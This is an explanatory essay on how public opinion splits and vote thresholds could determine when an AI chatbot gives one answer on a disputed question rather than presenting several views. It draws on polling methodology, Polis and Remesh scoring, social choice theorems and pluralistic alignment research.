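# When a public opinion split counts as settled: vote thresholds for AI behavior

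## What an opinion split is and what an AI can do with it

AI developers and researchers now ask members of the public how AI systems should behave. An opinion split is the percentage of respondents who agree, disagree or pass on a statement. A threshold is the vote share required for a stated consequence to follow. Here, the consequence is that a chatbot may take a side, which means giving one position as the answer without setting out the alternatives. A question counts as settled when the chatbot has that permission.

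Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 residents of a city whether they agree with the statement "The city should close its center to private cars," and everyone either agrees or disagrees. The split could be 600 to 400 in favor, or 900 to 100. A week later, a resident asks an AI system whether the city should close its center to cars. How should the system answer in each case?

At 60/40, a plain yes would leave out a view that two residents in five hold. At 90/10, a two-sided answer starts to look odd, since it may give half its space to the view of one resident in ten. But in both cases the answer depends on how much people value quiet streets, easy access and trade for the shops, and a head count doesn't show that the 100 residents in the minority are mistaken.

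### Issue opinion and conduct opinion

The firm asked the residents in the example about cars, but not about the AI. A person's issue opinion is their view on the disputed question itself, and their conduct opinion is their view on what the AI should do when someone asks it that question. People who agree on the issue can disagree about conduct. Suppose the firm goes back to the 1,000 residents in the 90/10 version and asks whether an AI should give one answer or both sides. If all 100 opponents and 540 of the 900 supporters want both sides, then 64% of the residents want the AI to present both sides, even though 90% of them agree about cars.

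The reverse case, where an evenly split public wants a straight answer from the AI, is harder to act on. Each half would want a different answer, so a vote for "take a side" would not determine which side to take.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured both kinds of opinion in the same people. They asked 7,434 participants in the United States for their positions on four of 20 disputed policy issues. Participants then rated one AI answer on each issue, without knowing which model had produced it. Some answers argued for one side. Others, which the researchers call balanced, gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence on tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants gave about 0.75 to answers that argued their own side and just under 0.5 to answers that argued the other. Balanced answers scored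 0.68 with the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 with the more liberal side. People who disagreed about a policy mostly agreed about the balanced answer, and their approval of it was on average less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that argued their own side.

Balanced answers did worse than average on some issues. On abortion, the balanced answer lost 26% among conservatives, and on shifting police funds to social services, it lost 14% among liberals. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant who rated a balanced answer on school vouchers objected that there were not two sides to consider.

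By these averages, approval of a one-sided answer is about 0.06 higher than approval of the balanced answer among the people it favors, and about 0.21 lower among the rest. Its mean approval over the whole public is therefore higher only where supporters outnumber opponents by more than roughly 3.5 to 1, a majority of about 78%. In the two opening cases, the balanced answer has higher mean approval at 60/40 (0.69 to 0.64), and the one-sided answer does at 90/10 (0.72 to 0.69).

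The data don't support treating 78% as a threshold. Stray and colleagues picked the issues that most divide Americans, so their ratings may not carry over to a 90/10 issue, where the minority could be angrier or the majority less patient. They also propose a different measure from the mean. They define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible while keeping the two sides' approval equal, regardless of each side's size. There is therefore a split at which the majority's answer wins only if we average over people instead of weighing the two sides equally.

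### Agree, disagree and pass

The example so far has left out people who decline to choose. On Polis, an open-source platform, participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. If a statement gets 60 agrees, 10 disagrees and 30 passes, agreement is 60% of all votes (60/100) but 86% of decided votes (60/70). A developer with an 80% threshold would call the question settled only if it excluded passes.

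Each count rests on an assumption about the 30 people who passed. Dropping them assumes they would divide as the others did, six to one. Keeping them in the total has the same effect on the percentage who agree as counting them as disagreeing. The split would be 90/10 if all 30 made up their minds and agreed, and 60/40 if they all disagreed, so the passes could account for the whole difference between the two opening cases.

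Polis includes passes in the total number of votes. *Group Informed Consensus*, a documentation page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, estimates the chance that a random member of a group agrees with a statement by dividing the number of agrees by the total number of votes. It suggests adding 1 to the agrees and 2 to the total, so that a statement with no votes starts at 50%. With 60 agrees, 10 disagrees and 30 passes, this gives 61/102, or 59.8%. A statement with 60 agrees and 40 disagrees gets the same estimate, although four times as many people disagreed with it. The correction matters mainly in small groups. If only two people vote and both agree, the estimate is 75% instead of 100%.

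Polis reports heavy passing separately, in an *Areas of uncertainty* section that lists statements on which more than 30% of the participants who saw them passed. The statement in the example would not be listed, because its pass rate is exactly 30%.

The same problem arises in ordinary surveys, which offer more answer options. Verasight's *Seven in ten say diplomacy is the best path to world peace* reports an April 2025 poll of 1,000 American adults. About 72% agreed that diplomacy and negotiations are the best way for America to ensure world peace, 6% disagreed, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 5% had no opinion.

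| Agree / disagree / neither or pass | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, decided answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 60 / 10 / 30 | 60% | 86% |
| 72 / 6 / 22 (Verasight) | 72% | 92% |
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 90% | 90% |

The Verasight poll has a third reading. "Neither agree nor disagree" is arguably an opinion, so an analyst might drop only the people with no opinion, which gives 76%. None of these figures is wrong, but a threshold is incomplete unless it specifies its base. A developer learns much less from a bare "72%" than from the three shares together.

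### Agreement rates are not a split between rivals

In a 60/40 split on one statement, each person is on only one side, but the same person can agree with two separate statements that conflict. Suppose 65% of a city's residents agree that it should close its center to all private cars, and 70% agree that people who live there should be able to drive to their own door. The city cannot do both, yet at least 35% of residents agreed with both, since the two rates add up to 135%. An AI that treated every statement above 60% as settled could assert either one, depending on which the user asked about.

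Part of the trouble with opinion splits comes from the format of the survey question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns that some respondents, more often the less educated and less informed, tend to agree with whatever statement they read. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* describes the same tendency to answer True, Agree or Yes regardless of the question. Pew recommends asking respondents to choose between alternative statements, and when it tested that format on one values question, it got a very different result.

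Polling on war and peace provides a real example of competing claims. In the summer of 2002, 62% of Americans in a Pew Research Center values survey said that military strength is the best way to ensure peace, which conflicts with the 72% support for diplomacy in the Verasight poll. When Pew put both options in one question, in *Views of foreign policy* (2019), 73% chose diplomacy and 26% chose military strength. Opinion also changed between 2002 and 2019, so the gap between 62% and 26% does not measure the effect of the question format. But the 2019 question produced an exclusive split, with shares that add up to nearly 100%, which the separate polls could not do.

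Two statements can also describe nearly the same policy when only one of them has majority support. *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants and 45% supported "amnesty" for essentially the same people.

An exclusive question with more than two options can still produce more than one split. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on how models can reflect human disagreement, uses a made-up case close to the one above, in which 50% would expand car-free streets broadly, 30% would expand them with exemptions and 20% would keep current access. The result can be correctly reported as 80/20 for expansion or 50/50 on broad expansion, and the person who writes the question decides which one the AI's developer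 sees.

### Overton, steerable and distributional responses

A developer can use a split in more than one way. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the three terms that researchers now use for AI behavior that reflects more than one view. The three-way question about car-free streets illustrates each.

An Overton response covers the range of reasonable views in a single answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. On car-free streets, an Overton response might read: "Some residents want car-free streets throughout the center, for safety and cleaner air. Others would accept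 them if buses, deliveries and disabled drivers kept access. A third group would leave the streets as they are, because shops and commuters depend on cars."

Wu and Bodhwani add a test that measures coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of people's actual views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of views in the answer that people actually hold. An answer with two of the three positions above and one that nobody holds would score two thirds on both. Validity is needed because a model can raise its coverage just by listing more views.

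A steerable response speaks from a perspective that the user or operator has chosen. If a user asks for an answer that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility, the system might reply, "Given that priority, the city should expand car-free streets only where permit holders can still drive to the door." The response succeeds if it follows faithfully from that perspective. Sorensen and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide which perspectives a user may choose, which is much like deciding which answers are reasonable.

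A model is distributional if, across many conversations, it gives each answer y to a question x with the same probability, P(y | x), as a reference population does. Asked about car-free streets in 1,000 separate conversations, it would reply "Yes, expand them broadly" in about 500, recommend exemptions in about 300 and defend current access in about 200. Each user sees only one of these answers and has no sign that other users get different ones. This is more useful to a researcher simulating a survey than to a resident who wants advice.

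The definition also depends on whose shares the model has to match. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other favor an option. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall 50/50 split.

### What a threshold decides

A developer uses a threshold to choose between an Overton response and taking a side. Steerable and distributional models don't need one, because a steerable model follows the chosen perspective whether opinion splits 60/40 or 90/10, and a distributional model uses the shares directly. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) also includes refusal, avoidance and open disclosure of the model's viewpoint, which a threshold does not affect.

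The definitions in the *Roadmap* contain a threshold, but no number. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct, and not merely reasonable, if people can conclusively verify it or if "the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree" with it. They also suggest polling for a minimum level of support below which a view drops out of the Overton window. The first cut-off is for taking a side, and the second is for including a view. If there are only two views and nobody passes, the cut-offs are equivalent, because leaving out every view below 15% means taking a side above 85%. With more than two views, they can differ. If five positions hold 40%, 15%, 15%, 15% and 15%, a rule that drops everything below 20% leaves only the 40% view, and the AI takes a side that most people reject.

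Stray and colleagues discuss one principled way to set the lower cut-off. If an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population gets a place. In the car example, the 400 opponents in the first version are guaranteed a place once the answer has room for three positions, while the 100 opponents in the second version are guaranteed one only when it has room for ten.

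There are five main positions on when an AI should take a side on a question that divides public opinion. The simplest sets one threshold for every question, perhaps a supermajority of two thirds or 80%. A stricter one requires high support in each of several groups, so that a large overall majority cannot override a group that objects. Polis's group-aware consensus score is based on this idea. Some people would vary the threshold with the topic and the stakes. Others hold that a vote share shows only what people think and cannot settle a question, whether it is 60% or 99%. The fifth position replaces the threshold with a gradual scale, so that the AI's emphasis shifts as opinion does.

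## One fixed share for every question

Suppose an AI developer publishes one rule for every question: the chatbot takes a side when at least 80% of all respondents, including those who passed, support that side, and presents alternatives otherwise. Anyone with the survey results can work out how the chatbot should answer and complain if it answers differently. Campaigners on both sides of a question know before the survey how much support they need.

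The main advantage of one fixed share is that the developer can't choose the threshold after seeing the result. A company that opposes a tax on data centers may find that 81% of the public supports one. If it sets thresholds question by question, it can decide that taxation is a sensitive subject and requires 85%. With one published threshold, it would have to break its own rule in public to do this. The company still writes the survey questions, which leaves it some room to steer the result.

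A 2005 referendum in British Columbia shows what committing to a threshold in advance involves. *Counting the Many* (Schwartzberg, 2013), a history and critique of supermajority rules, describes how a citizens' assembly studied the province's electoral system for months and proposed a new one. The government had required the proposal to win 60% of the province-wide vote and a majority in 60% of the districts. It won a majority in 77 of 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so it failed. If the government had been free to choose the threshold after the count, it could have justified either outcome.

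Institutions that fix vote shares in advance usually set different shares for different decisions. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List 2003, a draft of their 2006 article of the same name) gives examples. In the United States, Congress can declare war by a simple majority, but the Senate needs three fifths to close a debate and both houses need two thirds to override a veto. An English jury can convict by ten to two. These practices support announcing a threshold before the vote more than they support using the same threshold for every question, so a developer would have to justify the number itself.

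### Simple majority and May's theorem

The obvious candidate is one half, and the standard argument for it is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. A group votes on two options, and a rule turns the votes into one of three outcomes: the first option wins, the second wins, or they tie. In Goodin and List's version, the theorem has five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives an outcome for every possible combination of votes.
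- Anonymity: only the number of votes for each option matters, and it makes no difference who cast them.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the outcome switches too.
- Monotonicity: if some voters move toward an option and nobody moves away from it, the outcome can't move against it.
- Positive responsiveness: if the outcome is a tie and one voter then moves toward an option, that option wins.

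Simple majority is the only rule that meets all five. If the 1,000 residents in the car example divide 500 to 500 and then all switch sides, the count is unchanged, so by anonymity the outcome stays the same. By neutrality the outcome must also reverse, so it must be a tie, the only outcome that is its own reverse. If one opponent of closure then changes sides, closure wins 501 to 499 by positive responsiveness, and by monotonicity further switches in its favor can't undo that. The same argument applies to switches against closure, so the outcome is fixed at every split.

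The theorem also covers people who pass. *Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022) defines simple majority by comparing only the numbers for and against. If 11 residents are for closure, 9 are against and 980 pass, closure wins, and a chatbot that followed the rule would recommend it.

A chatbot can respond to a tie by presenting alternatives, whereas an election has to fill an office. Under simple majority, the chatbot would present alternatives only at exactly 500 to 500 and would take a side at 501 to 499. This follows from positive responsiveness, the condition that a single changed vote breaks a tie. A developer has little reason to accept that condition, since one resident's change of mind is a weak basis for dropping a balanced answer.

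Goodin and List prove that, without that condition, any rule that meets the other four lets an option win when its lead reaches some number of votes, m, and declares a tie when neither lead is that large. With m = 1 the rule is simple majority, and with m = 1,000 it requires all 1,000 residents to agree. The developer's 80% threshold corresponds to m = 600 (800 minus 200) if nobody passes. The four conditions therefore support the form of the developer's rule and exclude a rule that requires 80% for yes and 60% for no, but thresholds of 51% and 99% meet them as well as 80% does.

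A developer could also count opinions about how the AI should behave, with "present alternatives" as a third option on the ballot. May's theorem doesn't apply to three options. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) arrives at a different rule, Minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

### Supermajorities with a third outcome

Goodin and List's case for supermajorities starts from three things a group might want from a voting rule: a veto for minorities, equal treatment of the options, and no ties when one option has more votes than the other. They prove that no rule can provide all three. Simple majority provides no minority veto. The usual supermajority rule, such as the one for amending a constitution, treats the options unequally, because existing law stays in force if the amendment falls short. The remaining possibility is to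 accept ties by requiring the same supermajority for each option, so that neither wins if both fall short.

Goodin and List call this a symmetrical special-majority rule, and the developer's 80% threshold is an example. They think its main drawback is that it leaves too much undecided. That matters less for a chatbot, which can still give an answer when neither side reaches the threshold. One of their examples has the same structure and involves a drug with mild benefits and mild side effects. The state licenses the drug if it is 90% certain that the drug works, bans it if it is 90% certain that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it without official approval.

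With an 80% threshold, any 201 of the 1,000 residents can block either answer, whereas blocking one under a simple majority takes 500. The drawback is that the chatbot presents alternatives whenever 201 to 799 residents are in favor. A group that makes up 15% of the city also cannot block an answer unless others join it. Scores based on group agreement address this problem.

A high threshold leaves more questions open when voters are more divided. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) models a polarized parliament with a growing number of independent legislators. Under a two-thirds rule, the approval rate falls sharply once there are enough independents, and the parliament is nearly paralyzed. A chatbot that applied the same rule to a similarly divided public would give a balanced answer to almost every question.

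Another argument for a high threshold is consistency. Suppose a third of the residents believe the city must meet a clean-air limit, that this requires closing the center to cars, and that the city should therefore close it. Another third want the limit, think the city can meet it without closing the center, and oppose closing it. The last third agree that the limit requires closure but want neither. Two thirds then support the limit, two thirds think it requires closure, and two thirds oppose closure. With a 60% threshold, the chatbot would assert all three positions in separate conversations, even though they contradict each other and each resident's own views are consistent.

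Goodin and List report a theorem of List's: if people vote on s linked statements and each person's views are consistent, a threshold above (s − 1)/s guarantees that the accepted statements are consistent too. The threshold must be above two thirds for three statements and above three quarters for four, so 80% is enough for both. It must be above 80% for five statements and above 90% for ten. A chatbot answers questions about far more linked statements than that, so the guarantee would require a threshold close to unanimity. The guarantee also fails when respondents contradict themselves, like the residents who agreed with two conflicting statements about private cars.

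### The 64% rule

The best-known theoretical argument for one particular supermajority concerns choices among many options. For example, a city might be choosing among broad street closure, closure with exemptions, and current access. A third of residents rank them in that order. Another third prefer exemptions, then current access, then broad closure, and the last third prefer current access, then broad closure, then exemptions. Broad closure then beats exemptions, exemptions beat current access, and current access beats broad closure, each by two to one. So whichever policy the city adopts, two thirds of residents would replace it with one of the others.

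Raising the threshold doesn't by itself remove such cycles. With ten options and ten groups arranged in the same way, each option loses to another by 90% to 10%. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) show in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that a 64% requirement eliminates cycles if voters' attitudes are similar enough. They restrict both the kind of preferences each person can have and how those preferences are distributed across the population. Their later article, *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), gives conditions under which no rival can win 64% against the mean voter's favorite outcome.

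A simple case shows where the 64% comes from. Each resident's ideal policy is a point on a graph, with the number of closed streets on one axis and the hours of closure on the other. We assume that residents prefer whichever proposal is closer to their own point, and that the points fill a region evenly, without gaps or dents. If one proposal is at the average of all the points, a rival attracts only the residents on its side of the line halfway between the two. That side doesn't contain the average point, so in a region of this shape it can hold at most 5/9 of the residents, or about 56%. Adding more policy dimensions raises the limit, but never above 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, so no rival reaches 64%.

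The 64% rule doesn't help a developer decide when a yes/no question is settled, because the rule is meant to prevent cycles and two options can't form one. The theorem also assumes broadly similar attitudes, while a developer needs a threshold mostly for questions that divide people into opposing camps. The preferences in the three-way example don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the 64% rule wouldn't stop that cycle because each majority is two thirds. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) lists two purposes of supermajority requirements, preventing cycles and protecting the status quo from accidental majorities. The second is closer to a developer's concern, since a chatbot shouldn't reverse its advice whenever opinion crosses 50%.

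### Votes as evidence

A developer could instead treat each vote as evidence about the right answer. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time in a group of 11 and about 99.9% of the time in a group of 1,001.

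Among groups of the same size, a larger share is stronger evidence. *On the significance of the absolute margin* (List, 2004) shows that across groups of different sizes, the evidence depends on the majority's lead in votes and not on its share, because opposing votes cancel out. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favor by p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a voter is right, and each vote against divides the odds by the same amount. If both answers are equally likely before the vote, and the majority has h votes and the minority k, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power h − k. For voters who are right 55% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 11/9.

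| Votes | Share | Lead | Odds that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 8 | about 5 to 1 |
| 504 to 496 | 50.4% | 8 | about 5 to 1 |
| 600 to 400 | 60% | 200 | about 2.7 × 10^17 to 1 |

List adds that the result also depends on how likely the answer was before the vote. If the odds were 99 to 1 against it, a vote of 9 to 1 in favor still leaves them at about 20 to 1 against.

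On this model, a fixed share is the wrong kind of threshold. A developer who wanted to be 95% sure would need a lead of at least 15 votes. A vote of 508 to 492 would be enough, but a unanimous vote in a group of ten would make the developer only 88% sure. List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, makes the same point about the German parliament, which requires a two-thirds majority for certain laws. In 1949 it had 402 members, so two thirds meant a lead of 134 votes. By 1994 it had 672 members, and the same lead required only 60% of the votes.

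An 80% threshold would also miss most of the right answers. If each resident has a 55% chance of being right, about 55% of a large public will support the right answer, so that share will almost never reach 80%.

Odds of 10^17 to 1 from an ordinary 60/40 poll suggest that something is wrong with the assumptions. Residents read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their views aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 residents take their views from ten commentators with 100 followers each, and each commentator is right 55% of the time. A 600 to 400 vote then counts as only 6 to 4, and the odds fall to about 1.5 to 1. A 900 to 100 vote counts as 9 to 1, with odds of 5 to 1. Here the share does carry information, but only for someone who knows the number of independent sources, which the poll doesn't report.

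List shows that the share alone could determine the strength of the evidence only if voters became less reliable, in a particular way, as the group grew. Suppose ten people who are each right 55% of the time split 90/10. The same split among 1,000 people would be equally strong evidence if each of them were right only 50.05% of the time. The jury theorem would then fail, because adding voters would no longer make the majority more reliable.

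The margin result also requires voters to be equally reliable whichever answer is true, and the tendency to agree with any statement violates this. Suppose people agree with 75% of true statements and 65% of false ones. An "agree" is then weak evidence for a statement, and a "disagree" is more than twice as strong as evidence against it. Multiplying the odds as before shows that agreement has to exceed about 70% before it supports the statement at all, and that 60% agreement is strong evidence against it. This is a reason to look at shares and to require more than half, but the break-even share depends on how people respond to each question, so no single number works for all of them.

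All of these calculations assume that the question has a correct answer. List separates cases such as a criminal trial, where the defendant either did or didn't commit the crime, from decisions that depend on political values, where there may be no independent standard of correctness. Whether to close a city center depends partly on political values. To the extent that it does, the assumption that a resident is right 55% of the time doesn't apply, and a supermajority requirement has to be justified on procedural grounds such as the minority veto.

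### Whether presenting alternatives is a neutral fallback

Schwartzberg objects to the veto itself. In British Columbia, 42.3% of voters prevailed over 57.7% because they preferred the existing system. She argues that democracies owe citizens equal respect for their judgment, and that a rule favoring supporters of the status quo denies them that respect. Powerful groups can use the veto as easily as vulnerable ones, as opponents of civil rights laws did with the filibuster in the United States Senate. She accepts the bias when there is a moral or epistemic reason for it, as in jury trials.

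Schwartzberg's critics dispute parts of her argument. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that supermajority rules satisfy anonymity, meaning the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote, so they treat outcomes unequally, not voters. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, notes that she accepts some bias toward the status quo because people need to plan their lives. He adds that her alternatives, such as two majority votes separated in time, build that bias in. Qvortrup and Trueblood argue that binding referendums on constitutional issues need a supermajority to achieve the equality that majority rule is meant to provide.

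The chatbot's threshold avoids the usual form of the objection, because yes and no require the same share. But the rule still favors balanced answers, since taking a side requires 800 votes out of 1,000 and presenting alternatives requires none. If 790 residents support closure and all of them want a straight answer, they still get a balanced one. Goodin and List quote a complaint by the political theorist Brian Barry that the status quo couldn't win the required majority either, and the same is often true of the balanced answer.

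A balanced answer can also favor one position in practice. If residents read it and stay undecided, the cars stay in the center, which is what opponents of closure want. Goodin and List argue that leaving a matter open always benefits someone, citing Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections. Candidates needed votes from more than half of all registered voters, so low turnout left many seats empty, which helped the Communist Party. One chatbot answer has a much weaker effect than an empty seat, and the effect is harder to predict, since a reader who learns the arguments for closure may come to support it.

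Goodin and List put the burden of proof on whoever defends the asymmetry. A developer can cite the study by Stray and colleagues, in which the two sides approved of balanced answers nearly equally, except on abortion and police funding. A developer could also argue that wrongly taking a side does more harm than wrongly holding back, but the harm from each mistake differs between questions.

Another option is to change what happens when no answer reaches the threshold. Goodin and List propose that a federation leave questions it can't settle by supermajority to lower levels of government. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a steerable response, where the user chooses the perspective. The developer could also use the split in the user's own city, if a survey there gives a clearer result than the national one.

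### Acceptance by the outvoted

A high threshold means fewer people disagree with the chatbot's answer, but it doesn't measure how strongly they object. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023), an opinion column, describes an alternative from Schwartzberg's work, which defines consensus as whatever the community is willing to let stand as its view, even if a large minority disagrees. A developer could test for this by asking opponents of closure whether they would accept a chatbot that recommended it. If the 300 opponents in a city split 70/30 would accept it and the 100 opponents in a city split 90/10 would not, the 70/30 split has a better claim to be settled.

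When people accept a decision they opposed, political scientists call it "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues measured it in an experiment with 181 people in the United States (*AI and Collective Decisions*, 2026). Participants voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers. They then saw a simulated decision, which always went against them. Before that, about half had explored a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. About half had also taken a 45-minute interview with an AI.

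Among participants who hadn't taken the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though the evidence for this increase was weaker (p = 0.06). Support for the policies barely changed. Among participants who had taken the interview, trust rose by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when they lost.

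The experiment didn't vary the size of the majority, so it can't show whether people accept a 90/10 defeat more readily than a 60/40 one. The decisions had no real consequences, and the researchers chose which profiles to display so that the average support matched the announced result. But trust rose under the same voting rule because participants could hear from people who disagreed with them. One participant who had seen only the result said of the others, "I would want to know their reasoning."

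## Agreement required in every group

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 residents in the car example have no car and 200 own one. Among residents without a car, 720 (90%) agree that the city should close its center to private cars. Among car owners, 30 (15%) agree. In total, 750 residents (75%) agree, so a chatbot with a fixed two-thirds threshold would recommend closure. If the developer required two-thirds support in each group, the chatbot would present alternatives, because support among car owners is below two-thirds.

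A total of 75% could also come from a city where 600 of the 800 residents without a car and 150 of the 200 car owners support closure. That city has just as many opponents, but car owners are no more likely than other residents to be among them. A developer might reasonably be more willing to take a side there than in a city where the people the policy would burden reject it.

A rule that treats the two cities differently gives up May's anonymity condition, because its result depends on who cast the votes. The developer then has to decide which groups count and how to combine their agreement rates. Anthropic and others have selected rules for AI systems using scores from two platforms, Polis and Remesh, which differ in how they define groups and combine the rates.

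### How Polis forms groups and scores statements

Polis doesn't need to know who owns a car, because it infers groups from the way people vote. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the procedure:

1. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree is +1, a disagree is −1 and a pass is 0. Where a participant hasn't seen a statement, Polis fills in the average of the votes that other people cast on it. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
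2. A method called principal components analysis reduces each row to two coordinates, which place the participant on a map. The first coordinate is the weighted sum of votes on which participants differ most, and the second captures as much as possible of the remaining difference. If residents who want closure also tend to want bus lanes and oppose new parking garages, those three statements will weigh heavily in the first coordinate.
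3. People who cast few votes land near the middle of the map, since their rows consist mostly of averages. Polis moves them outward by a factor of √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the middle.
4. An algorithm called k-means divides the map into k groups. It starts with k center points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats.
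5. Polis tries every k from 2 to 5 and keeps the number that best separates the groups, as measured by how close participants are to their own group compared with the others. A new k has to come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it.

Polis then estimates the agreement rate in each group and multiplies the rates to get the group-aware consensus score. If the groups on the map matched car ownership exactly, closure would score 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 in the first city. In the city where 75% of each group agrees, it would score 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

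The Computational Democracy Project designed the score so that a single small group, if united, can keep a statement from scoring high. It expects the score to favor statements with 70–80% support in all groups over those backed only by a few large groups. For example, three groups at 75% support give a score of 0.42, while two unanimous groups and a third at 15% give 0.15.

### Minimum group agreement

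On Remesh, participants also write statements and rate each other's, but the organizers usually define the groups beforehand, for example by nationality or age. A statement's score is the agreement rate in the group that agrees with it least.

| City | Total | Group rates | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car owners object | 75% | 90% and 15% | 0.135 | 0.15 |
| Both groups agree equally | 75% | 75% and 75% | 0.56 | 0.75 |

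The minimum is easier to interpret than the product because it is a vote share. A minimum of 0.75 means that at least 75% of every group agrees. The product also guarantees a level of agreement in every group. No group's rate can exceed 1, so the product can't be higher than the lowest rate, and a product of 0.72 means that at least 72% of every group agrees. But 72% agreement in every group doesn't guarantee a product of 0.72, since two groups at 72% have a product of only 0.52.

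A fixed product threshold also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows:

| Number of groups | Agreement each group needs for a product of 0.72 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 94% |

Suppose Polis finds two groups, and 85% of each supports closure. The product of the two support rates is just over 0.72, so the question counts as settled. More people then vote on other statements, and Polis regroups the participants into three groups because three describe them better. If support for closure is still 85% in each group, the product falls to 0.61, and the chatbot goes back to presenting alternatives although nobody has changed their mind about closure. A developer can prevent this by taking the kth root of the product, where k is the number of groups. Support of 85% in every group then gives 0.85 regardless of the number of groups.

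Splitting a group can lower the minimum agreement rate across groups but never raise it, because if the parts agree at different rates, one of them must fall below the original group's rate. Dividing residents by age, sex, district, income and car ownership creates many chances for one group to fall short. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used the minimum in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, keeping statements whose lowest group rate exceeded a threshold. They saw a risk in relying on this measure with many demographic divisions, so they also selected statements using the method behind Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X, and combined the two sets.

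### Replacing one division with many

Both scores divide the public into groups in only one way. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structure of Bridging* that a single division can miss important conflicts. ("Bridging" is the researchers' term for support from people who otherwise disagree.) Suppose Polis divides residents by their views on cars, and each group has four tenants for every landlord. A statement that 95% of tenants and 10% of landlords agree with would get 78% agreement in each group. It would do well on both scores even though nearly all landlords reject it.

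Blair and colleagues also show that the product and the minimum of the groups' approval rates can rank two splits of the same total vote in opposite order. In their example, one group has 70 people, the other has 30, and 60 of the 100 approve of a statement. If 42 approvers come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, both groups approve at 60%, so the minimum is 0.60 and the product is 0.36. If 30 come from each group, the rates are 43% and 100%, so the minimum drops to 0.43 but the product rises to 0.43.

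For a given total, the minimum is highest when the groups approve at equal rates, and the product is highest when they contribute equal numbers of approvers. Blair and colleagues consider both legitimate ways to define bridging. The product reflects the number of pairs of approvers from different groups, which is 756 in the first case (42 × 18) and 900 in the second (30 × 30). It may be good for finding statements that connect people, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a chatbot may take a side, because it ranks a statement that most of the larger group rejects above one that both groups support.

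Their alternative uses every statement in the conversation to divide the participants. To score the statement about closure, an analyst would split the participants by whether they agree or disagree with a statement about parking fees, and measure support for closure in each group. The analyst would then do the same with every other statement and average the results. Blair and colleagues prove that any score must have this form if it meets three conditions. The score for a combined set of statements must be the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by size. The score also can't depend on participants' names, and it can't change if every participant is duplicated.

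Pairwise disagreement is the first of two proposed ways to score each split. A split with a share w of participants on one side, and approval rates a₁ and a₂ on the two sides, scores 4w(1 − w)a₁a₂. This is the Polis product (a₁a₂) multiplied by a weight (4w(1 − w)) that shrinks when one side is small. Averaged over all splits, the score is proportional to the total disagreement among approvers, counted pair by pair. Two approvers who vote differently on most other statements add a lot to the score, and two who always vote alike add nothing.

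The second is the p-mean, (w·a₁^p + (1 − w)·a₂^p)^(1/p), where p can be any value up to 1. At p = 1 it is simply the total share who approve. As p falls, the less favorable side counts for more, until only the minimum matters. The split between car owners and other residents gives:

| p | Score for 90% and 15% |
|---|---|
| 1 (total share) | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.63 |
| −1 | 0.45 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.15 |

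One fixed share and minimum group agreement are therefore two ends of the same scale, and a developer could choose a point between them. With a two-thirds threshold, closure passes at p = 1 and already fails at p = 0. Blair and colleagues derive the whole family from simple conditions, but those conditions don't determine p, so the developer still has to decide how much extra weight to give a reluctant group.

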